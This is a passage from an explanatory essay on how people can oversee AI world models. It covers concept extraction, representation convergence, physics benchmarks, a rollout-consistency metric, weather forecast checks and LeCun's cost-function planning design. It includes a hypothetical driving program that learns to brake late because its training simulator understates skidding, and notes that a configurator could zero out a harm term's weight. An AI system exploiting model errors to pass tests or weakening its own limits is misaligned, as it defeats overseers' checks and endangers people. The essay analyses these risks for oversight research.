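| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall score rose from 25% to 47%. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right because the study had only four players and no comparison group. Part of the gain may have come from players learning to expect strange-looking moves in general.

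One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but losing otherwise. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the connection between the two puzzles isn't obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

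People may learn to apply a concept without being able to write it down, which is a problem for an overseer who needs a written rule. In chess, it is easy to check whether people have learned a concept from AlphaZero, because AlphaZero is stronger than any person and its moves can serve as the answers. A team that extracted a new concept from a robot's model would have to find out separately whether the concept was worth learning.

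### Features in a protein model

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as Evo 2 learns from DNA. *InterPLM* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to such a model and compares the resulting features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record what is known about proteins. The study matched 2,548 features per layer to Swiss-Prot concepts, but only 46 individual neurons.

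A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, which probably explains part of that difference. Several features can also match the same annotation, so the 2,548 features may represent fewer concepts than that. Still, the comparison suggests that the model spreads most of what it encodes across many neurons.

A feature with no match may be noise, or it may track something that biologists haven't recorded. *InterPLM* describes several ways to investigate. A language model can describe a feature, and researchers can then test whether the description predicts which other proteins strongly activate that feature. These descriptions predicted activation well even where Swiss-Prot had no annotation. If a feature responds to the same binding site in dozens of labelled proteins and to a similar stretch of an unlabelled one, the database may be missing an entry that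 a biologist can add. Researchers can also strengthen a feature and see whether the model's predictions change as expected.

Features that identify single amino acids appeared even when the researchers randomised the model's embeddings, so a match with something that simple reflects the data and isn't evidence of what the model learned. The other checks can show that a feature is consistent and influences the model, but only laboratory work can show that an unfamiliar feature corresponds to anything in a living cell.

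### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. His model predicted orbits very well but couldn't explain them or be used to solve other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that applies far more widely. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them.

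Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Their inductive bias probe tests how the model learns something new. A few examples fit many possible rules, so a model's predictions for the remaining cases show what kind of rule it tends to learn. Under Newton's laws, the relevant state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If a new task depends only on that state, a model that uses the same state should give matching answers when the state is the same and usually different answers when it differs. The team retrained the orbit model on 100 small invented tasks of this kind. It often gave similar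 answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

A second experiment used gravity itself. The team retrained the model on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then retrained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. Newton's law is

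F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state produced Newton's law every time.

The strange formulas probably aren't laws that the model computes, since a formula search will return a formula for almost any numbers. The variation between samples is better evidence that the model doesn't apply a single law, because a model that did would not produce that variation.

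An experiment with Othello suggests what such models learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a game-playing model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. Distinguishing between two such boards does not help a model that only has to predict legal moves.

### Two replies to the orbit experiment

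*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially unrelated. In Vafa and colleagues' released model, a linear probe recovered the true coordinates from the trained lists with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with coordinates this inaccurate can't reliably work out the planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate gravity.

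In a simpler test on waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The team then trained transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added to the earlier positions so that the models learned to tolerate their own errors. What a linear probe could read from these models depended on how many positions they received:

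| Positions received | Gravitational force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation suggests why. Over a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a · Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. If the sun is at (0, 0) and the planet is at (1, 0) on a circular orbit, with an acceleration of 1 towards the sun and a time step of 0.2, the planet's previous position was (0.98, −0.20). A straight line leads to (1.02, 0.20), and gravity pulls the planet back by 0.04, to (0.98, 0.20). A model that receives only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing that pull, but a model that receives a hundred can fit the ellipse and continue along it to the same point.

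The long-context models predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach over Newton's. An overseer who probed the hundred-position model only for force might also have concluded that it lacked a precise concept of the orbit, even though it had encoded a different human concept almost perfectly.

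Liu and colleagues' models thus contain a human concept, but people have to look for the right one to find it. This finding doesn't extend to the original model, whose map was too poor to support Newton's law. The probe results also don't show that the two-position model would apply Newton's law to a new task, which is the ability Vafa and colleagues tested for.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that retraining a model can destroy physics that the model had already encoded. It fits linear readouts to the frozen model's states and recovers physical quantities that retraining corrupts. This is a fair objection to using a retrained model to judge what the original contained. But developers routinely retrain a general model for a particular robot or task, and if retraining destroys the physics, the deployed model won't have it.

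### Why good predictors might share concepts

An overseer would have less to worry about if all capable models arrived at human-like concepts, and two hypotheses suggest they might. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, is that the world has a structure that many different learners will discover. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2024), is that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay that criticises both hypotheses, explains that they are appealing because, if they were true, a model's concepts would mirror human science and people could hope to understand them.

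The argument begins with the world. Suppose two cameras watch a cup, and the cup's position is the only thing that varies in both pictures. Someone who knows the position learns nothing more about the left picture from looking at the right one. Someone who sees either picture can work out the position. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the name "natural latent" to a variable with both properties. In symbols, for pictures X₁ and X₂ and a variable Λ,

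P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

*Natural Latents* offers an intuition, but no proof, that two pressures lead trained systems to the natural latent. A model with limited capacity that has to predict one picture from the other should keep only what the two share, and the natural latent is the smallest variable that captures all of it. A model that has to keep working when one camera fails should track whatever it can recover from either picture, and the natural latent is the largest variable that can be recovered from either one.

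Finally, people also make predictions. If the same pressures shaped human thought, human words should often name these variables. Translation between a model and a person should then be possible in principle, though someone would still have to work out which word matches which variable.

Each step can fail. The cup's weight affects how far it slides, but neither picture reveals it, so weight isn't a natural latent of the two pictures even though an overseer may care about it. The orbit experiments weaken the claim about learners. Force and the shape of the ellipse both support good predictions, and context length determined which one the network encoded more precisely. AlphaZero gives mixed evidence about people, because its piece values match human ones but it also uses ideas that world champions had missed.

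### What the similarity scores measure

Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. To measure this, a researcher can take a set of captioned photographs, find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and count how many match. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. Rotating a latent space doesn't change which points are neighbours, so the score doesn't reflect how each model's space is oriented. A high score therefore doesn't help an overseer find the direction that represents speed.

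*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence across different architectures and kinds of data as "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Other work from 2026 disputes how much converges. Convergence is hard to measure partly because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so larger models are more likely to score well by chance.

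*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects measures of similarity between models for chance. After the correction, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but the growth largely disappears in centred kernel alignment, a broader measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including distant ones. The result suggests that larger models are more alike in which items they represent as close together, but not in the overall layout.

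Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove the growth, so they regard agreement on the overall layout as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models come to share a large-scale structure of relations but agree much less on exact distances. It finds the same pattern in models that link video with text. Planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC's rely on exact distances.

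*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) challenges the idea that training makes models more alike. Across language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, centred kernel alignment, a measure of representational similarity, was 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Without the untrained baseline, 0.612 would look high. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. The measurements don't fully support this conclusion, because untrained networks may resemble each other for a different reason than trained ones do.

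Even a perfect score would not show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. If every cylinder in a set of photographs is a cup, a model that represents cups and a model that represents cylinders can group the photographs identically. The difference would appear only with a new object such as a candle, which is a cylinder but not a cup. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

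*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of image classifiers, which agree with people on ordinary photographs of apples. But a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Such changes rarely occur by accident, so someone has to search for them. A planner also searches, and it may find states that score well only because the model's concept differs from the human one.

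### From photographs to sensors and simulations

Most of this evidence comes from photographs, captions and other text, which people made or selected. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture, and caption writers mention what interests them. Two models trained on such material may agree because of the structure of the world or the habits of photographers and writers. *An Ontology of Representations* favours the second kind of explanation, citing shared training data and similar designs.

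The findings may carry over to V-JEPA 2, since people chose its training video too. They are much weaker evidence about a model trained on touch, lidar or simulated collisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares models with animals. Many mammals have similar edge detectors in the early visual cortex, because natural images have similar statistics everywhere, but their systems for planning and movement differ greatly between species. If world models follow the same pattern, models with different sensors could share simple features but differ in the parts that matter most for choosing actions.

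AlphaZero offers more direct evidence because it learned without human data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021, preprint) probed a second training run and found that human concepts developed very consistently across runs. The runs still assigned high probability to different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, one run gave a knight move a probability of 92.8% and a pawn move 2.0%, while another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. Many players today consider the two moves equally good, so perhaps neither is stronger.

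Chess is also an unusually favourable case for convergence. AlphaZero's input lists every piece exactly, the rules never change, and the training runs shared one architecture. Two robot models might differ in their cameras, their bodies and the gaps in their training data.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines this question for models that predict the effects of actions, an area it described in August as largely unexplored. Besides neighbour overlap, the paper uses model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. This test is more demanding because the second network must be able to use what the first encodes. But two world models could pass it while sharing a concept that no person has, so an overseer would still have to compare the models with human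 concepts directly, as McGrath and colleagues did using Stockfish's formulas.

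## How to test whether a world model's predictions are right

A world model whose concepts match no human ones may still predict well, so an overseer might judge it by its predictions alone. These are harder to check than much of what language models produce. A supervisor can run a program that a language model writes or look up the year it gives for a treaty, but a prediction about the world can't be checked until the event happens, and most of the predictions a planner uses concern events that never happen.

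In one set of tests, V-JEPA 2-AC's planner made 8,000 predictions for every action the robot arm carried out, and only one of them could be checked against what the camera recorded. That one isn't a fair sample, because the planner chose it for scoring well, and a prediction can score well either because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Physical events also vary: a ball dropped twice in the same way can roll to two different places, so a sensible prediction can still be wrong. Researchers have tried four ways to test predictions despite these problems: judging how real the output looks, measuring the model's prediction error on impossible events, counting successes at a task, and comparing rollouts with what happened.

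### How real the output looks

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice, from three angles. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a video generator the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a written description, and compares the next five seconds with the real recording. The simplest of its four measures is

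overlap = (area that moves in both videos) / (area that moves in either)

If 100 patches of the picture move in the real video and 100 move in the generated one, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50 divided by the 150 patches that move in either video, or 0.33. Other measures compare when the motion happens, how much there is, and how far the pixels differ. Two real recordings of the same experiment overlapped by only 0.68 on average, so the team set the agreement between real recordings at 100 points. The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5.

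To measure realism separately from physics, the team showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real clip and a generated one and asked which was generated. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini was right 86.9% of the time for one version of the generator Lumiere but only 55.6% for OpenAI's Sora, which made Sora the most convincing of the eight models. Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0. That score was low partly because Sora often cut between camera angles, which the benchmark penalises although a cut breaks no physical law. Across all eight models the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.25). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that more realistic video is more physically correct, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

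Other errors clearly violated physics. When a burning match was lowered into a glass of water, the video generator Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear from nowhere, and the match lit it. Each frame looked fine by itself.

These models are now old, and the benchmark also had faults. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant motion in 59. It corrected both problems and revised the scoring formula. Six newer generators then scored between 25 and 35 out of 100, and their ranking changed, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third. Under the original scoring formula, better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3.

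The audit also found that Sora 2's score on the original prompts had fallen from 42.8, in a single run in October 2025, to 12.7 by April 2026. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so outsiders can't see what changed. The October score was a poor guide to the product people were using in April.

For driving and robotics, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, catalogued faults in generated scenes. A blue car appeared from the back of a truck, traffic lights floated in the air, and a signal turned from red to green while a truck was crossing. The team used two other AI models to score six generators from 1 to 4 on picture quality, consistency over time, physics, and adherence to instructions and, for traffic scenes, traffic rules. Average scores ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Consistency over time was the weakest area, with every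 generator scoring 2.2 or below. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judges more reliable than the AI models that did the scoring.

They also tested systems that output robot movements. One of these, Octo, grasped the right object in 46.5% of its example tasks but only 9.3% of tasks with new instructions. It reached for things in the wrong place or closed the gripper at the wrong time. These faults would be easy to miss in a smooth video.

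*RoboGaze* (2026), which describes a system for finding faults in generated robot videos, states that when the system reports no failures, this means only that none was visible in the frames it sampled. A real robot might still be unable to make the movement shown.

### Surprise at impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at events that break their expectations, and psychologists use looking time to study what infants know. IntPhys, the set of matched possible and impossible clips that Joseph and colleagues used for their probes, was built for a similar test. In place of looking time, researchers use the model's own prediction error:

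surprise = distance between the predicted latent state and the encoded latent state

If a model's prediction error is higher when a ball passes through a wall than when it bounces off, the model seems to have learned that walls are solid. Prediction error could also help with oversight, because a robot could compute it continuously and stop when the error rises sharply, without anyone having to label data.

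In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether a model's prediction error is a reliable measure of physical surprise. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. The largest V-JEPA 2 model was given the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest.

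| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The model's error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. A researcher who had tested only the openings would have concluded that the model understood support. A single error threshold, chosen on separate scenes, separated possible from impossible clips with 80.7% accuracy over openings and 27.1% on solid platforms. Overall accuracy was 53.9%, where chance is 50%. The error exceeded the threshold in about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip of a ball coming to rest on a solid platform.

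The error also responded to changes unrelated to physics. On clips of colliding objects, replacing the video with one frozen frame usually raised a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's error, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. With DINO-WM, which predicts the effects of actions, changing the colours raised the error about 16 times as much as giving the model the wrong action did (0.050 against 0.003).

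These results come from one family of computer-rendered scenes and a few models. Wrong actions did raise the error in every action-conditioned model the team tried. The results also don't show that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge, since probes can find some. But a developer who wants a surprise alarm has to measure its false alarms and misses in the setting where the robot will work, including after ordinary changes such as new lighting or a repainted cupboard.

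### Success at a task

Developers mostly judge a planning model by whether the task gets done. Counting the cups a robot was told to put on a shelf, for example, is a good test of the robot but a weaker test of its world model, because the count also depends on everything else that training produced.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each learn a policy, which proposes actions, and a value estimate, which predicts the total reward still to come. TD-MPC2's planner simulates only three steps ahead and uses the value estimate for reward after that. It plans again from a new observation after each step, so an error in a longer rollout may never affect its actions.

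In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider of Helmholtz Munich tested how much we can infer about a dynamics model from success at a task. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). The true state of each task consists of only three to six numbers. They trained one version of each model on those numbers and another on camera images, repeating the training four times for every version. LeWorldModel learns without rewards, so they added a planner after training.

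Judged by reward, the usual standard, the versions that received the true state had all learned CartPole. DreamerV3 earned 871, TD-MPC2 878 and LeWorldModel 757, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

### Agreement with the true dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough observations:

1. f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁
2. if two latent states are equal, the true states are equal

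Here f̂ is the learned dynamics model, aₜ is the action, and zₜ is the latent state the encoder produces from the observations up to time t. The first condition requires the prediction to match what the encoder produces after the action is taken. The second requires the latent state to keep every part of the true state.

To measure the first condition, they start a rollout from an encoded observation, feed in the recorded actions, and let the model run for H steps without seeing anything new. Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, is the R² between the result and the encoder's output at that moment:

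LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

The sums run over test episodes, ẑ_H is the predicted state, and z̄_H is the average encoded state. For example, with one latent number and three episodes, the encoder might give 1, 2 and 3 while the rollouts predict 1, 2 and 2. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so LRC is 50%. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0%.

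The formula doesn't require labels or readable coordinates. The earlier model that stored a moving object as u and w scores 100% because it predicts the same pair of numbers the encoder would produce. An outside tester could therefore compute LRC from a model and its logs without knowing what any latent number means.

A high score isn't sufficient, because an encoder that tracked the cart and ignored the pole might be easy to predict. The researchers checked the second condition with probes, which do require the true values.

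Each model then went through 1,000 test episodes of random actions. On CartPole, LRC after ten steps was as follows:

| Model | Receives the true state | Receives camera images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards from images, although their rollouts were poor and got worse with length. In the most extreme case, a TD-MPC2 variant that received one image plus the true speeds earned 865, about as much as the version with the full state, but its LRC was 5.0% after 30 steps, which last well under a second in this task.

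By contrast, LeWorldModel's rollouts from images were accurate over ten steps, but it scored only 151. This is because swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps, and the model had no policy or value estimate to guide it beyond those steps.

To find out which parts of TD-MPC2 its performance depended on, the team removed its policy, reward and value networks and planned with the dynamics model alone. The versions that received the true state still scored about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, given a long enough planning horizon. The versions that received camera images levelled off at about 550 and 400. Both did well on Reacher because planning one step ahead is enough to solve it.

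Part of the trouble was recovering speed from images. Giving TD-MPC2 the true speeds raised its ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but the same change didn't help DreamerV3. Another part was that images scramble the state. When the team passed CartPole's five true state values through two layers of reversible formulas, which lose no information, LeWorldModel could no longer do the task.

The last test used a much larger TD-MPC2 model, which its developers had trained on 30 tasks with 11 kinds of simulated body. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11 (p = 0.56), so how well the model did a task didn't indicate how well it predicted. On several tasks, including most of those with a simulated walker, it earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. This model received states rather than images, so image input can't explain the poor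 predictions. Rollouts were worse for bodies with more moving parts.

The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that none of the models solves a task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. LeWorldModel with the true state had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps on CartPole and solved the task. Elsewhere the paper describes its results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and the results support that claim well. LRC is also a strict measure. In a separate simulation with perfect dynamics and a slightly noisy encoder, it fell sharply while the controller kept working.

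Inaccurate rollouts matter even when the robot succeeds. A rollout is the obvious thing to inspect before a robot moves, and an operator who checked TD-MPC2's predicted future for collisions could be approving a forecast that has little to do with what the arm will do. A developer may also reuse the dynamics model for a new task, where the old policy and value estimate are no help.

### Testing a driver inside the model that trained it

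Every test so far compares a model with recordings or with a simulator whose rules are known. Developers such as Tesla use world models both to train driving software and to test it. If the same model is used for both, the test can miss faults in the software that the model's mistakes caused during training.

Take a model that understates skidding in rain. A car's braking distance is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

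where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, a wet road with a friction of 0.4 gives a braking distance of 51 metres. Suppose the model renders the rain beautifully but moves the car as if friction were still 0.7, the value for a dry road. It then predicts 29 metres.

A driving program trained in this model, with a reward for short journeys, might learn to brake 35 metres before a queue of stopped cars. In the model it stops with 6 metres to spare, and it passes. On the real road it still has a speed of

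√(20² − 2 × 0.4 × 9.8 × 35) ≈ 11.2 metres per second

when it reaches the queue, which is about 40 kilometres an hour. A million more test drives in the model would produce a million more passes. Training makes this worse than an ordinary simulator error, because braking late saves time and the program gets rewarded for finding exactly the places where the model is too generous.

The friction values are invented, but the fault is plausible. *What-If World* (2026) gives video generators pairs of prompts that differ in one physical condition and compares the results. In one failure it describes, the road turned snowy but the vehicle moved as before. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns of a "cascading risk" when developers train planners on a world model's output, because the planners can learn the model's faults.

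A second world model is a poor check on the first if it learned from the same fleet's logs, which contain few skids. Even LRC would miss the error if the model generated the test episodes, because the predictions and "observations" would share the wrong friction. A test with a real car and a tape measure on a wet track would catch it, as would a comparison with a physics engine that uses measured friction. Baidu can compare Apollo World with real traffic for the same purpose, but ordinary traffic data will mostly show ordinary driving, so someone has to choose to test in the rain.

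### What weather forecasters can check

Weather forecasting is the best argument that people can oversee a model they can't read. GraphCast's middle layers are hard to interpret, but forecasters can check each of its forecasts against observations within about two weeks, as they have long done with other forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using its own learned model for operational forecasts in 2025.

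A weather model is easier to test than a robot's world model. The forecast doesn't change the weather, so testers don't have to check predictions about actions nobody has tried. There is also no planner choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. And testers can run the model on past data to find failures before anyone depends on it.

Modern systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. A common way to score one is the continuous ranked probability score:

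CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ · average |X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and a lower score is better. Suppose the wind reaches 48 metres per second. An ensemble of two forecasts, 30 and 50, scores 10 − 5 = 5. If both forecasts were 40, the score would be 8. The first ensemble does better because it included a forecast close to the observed speed. The formula rewards ensembles whose spread reflects the real uncertainty, as well as forecasts that are close to the observed value.

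*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested three AI systems on 178 tropical cyclones against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored for location, Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the storm's position better than the ensemble about 90% of the time. Its advantage in CRPS, a score for probabilistic forecasts, was larger around cyclones than across the whole globe. We would expect the opposite from a model that does well only on ordinary days.

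A model can score well overall and still forecast wind strength poorly. FGN and GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, both forecast peak winds that were too weak in the first days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. In tests on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 but a larger error in peak wind.

The weak winds may come from the training data. All three systems learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates the strongest cyclone winds. FGN had further training on a more accurate record, but its storms still looked more like ERA5's. A tester who checked the predictions only against ERA5 would have missed part of the error, much as the driving company missed the skid. Weather forecasters can avoid this because they also have independent estimates of each storm's wind and pressure.

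A storm unlike any in the training data is a harder problem. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues studied what they called "gray swan" cyclones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) recounts that an AI model trained without the strongest cyclones couldn't forecast Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues concluded that such models can't extrapolate from weaker storms. A later paper by Sun's group, cited in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), examined Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 and distinguished extrapolation from "translocation", where an event unprecedented in one place resembles one from elsewhere in the training data.

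Later results are mixed. In April 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models. On TCBench, another cyclone benchmark from 2026, an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. Chalumeau and colleagues make a good case that newer systems have become better at predicting storm location, but they didn't withhold the strongest storms from training, so we can't use their results to answer Sun's question. They also chose only storms that had really formed, which leaves out false alarms.

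A long record of daily scores isn't enough either, because it may not include rare events. For an event that happens on average once in 50 years, the chance of seeing at least one in a ten-year record is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A model could therefore pass more than 3,600 daily checks without being tested on the event that matters most. *WP-MIP* (2026), an international comparison of AI, hybrid and physics-based forecasts, covers a single year and acknowledges that this includes few rare events.

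Forecasters can test a model on extreme events without waiting for a disaster by withholding known extremes from training, as Sun's group did. They can also run a physics-based model beside the learned one and look closely when the two disagree. The physics-based model's equations don't come from the training data, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Few robot makers have a comparable model for checking predictions about a kitchen.

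## Setting goals and limits over a state people cannot read

Unlike a forecaster, who can ignore GraphCast, a robot acts on its model's predictions, so the people responsible for it need a way to set its goals and limits. In a planning system, they do this through the cost function. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) presents the best-known design for a general AI system built around a cost function. LeCun says such systems will be safe by design, but that depends largely on how well a cost function can identify harm in a latent state.

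### From a camera image to an action

LeCun's design plans with rollouts, much as V-JEPA 2-AC does. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the cost module adds up the scores of all the predicted states, s₁ to s_T, where V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the last:

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

The actor revises the sequence until F is low, then the robot carries out the first action or the first few and plans again. Control engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost function from data.

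The cost of a single state is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + … + v₁·TC₁(s) + v₂·TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which never changes. They measure the robot's present "discomfort", such as an overloaded joint, a low battery or dangerous heat. LeCun also suggests terms that make people's company rewarding and their pain unpleasant. The TC terms make up the critic, a network that learns to predict how high the intrinsic cost will be later on. To train it, the system takes a remembered state from time τ and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time δ afterwards, and minimises

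critic's loss = ‖IC(s_τ+δ) − TC(s_τ)‖²

With the critic, the system does not have to roll out every plan to its end. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v so that the system can pursue different subgoals at different times.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but the configurator can still change the weights on the cost's terms. If it set the weight on human pain close to zero, that term would remain in the system but have almost no effect. A developer who wants a permanent limit has to fix both the term and its weight.

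The design also has a faster mode, in which a policy network chooses an action from the latent state without using the world model or the cost function. The system trains this policy to imitate the plans it made earlier, so that it can perform a practised skill without planning. The policy will probably stay within a limit in situations like the ones it practised, but it may not in a new situation, and nothing checks its action against the limit before the robot moves.

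### The case for safety by design

LeCun believes the way developers make language models safer has a weakness. They train the models further on examples of good answers, but *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) points out that there are always more prompts than anyone can train for. A safety rule in a language model is therefore a learned tendency, which an unusual prompt may defeat. A planner would check its constraints every time it plans, even in situations nobody had foreseen. LeCun's 2024 lecture slides call this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

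LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has taken up the claim, describing systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, conceded that building such checks isn't simple but said that engineers can do it. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the task to making aeroplanes safe. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) quotes him blaming this year's incidents with AI agents on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

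Keeping the parts separate is an advantage because a developer can add a limit to the cost function without retraining the world model, and a user can't talk the planner out of the limit by rewording a request. The separation also helps explain why Nabla (2025) says world models will allow "deterministic, auditable decision-making". Nabla doesn't describe a mechanism in its announcement, but LeCun's design suggests one. The system could save the goal, the weights, the current latent state, and every candidate plan with its predicted states and scores. If it also saved the random numbers used in the search, an engineer could replay the decision exactly, or replay it with a stricter limit to see what the system would have done.

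Such a log would help engineers find the cause of an accident. Suppose the robot arm knocks over a glass. If the predicted latent state is close to the one the encoder produced afterwards, the dynamics model predicted accurately, and the cost function probably failed to penalise the result. If the two states are far apart, the dynamics model is the first thing to check. If the dynamics model and the cost function both seem sound, the search may have missed a better plan. An engineer can also log and replay a language model's answer, but the network has no separate parts for goal, prediction and choice.

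What the log can't establish is whether a number labelled "risk to the patient" measured the risk to the patient.

### What "do not hurt people" takes as input

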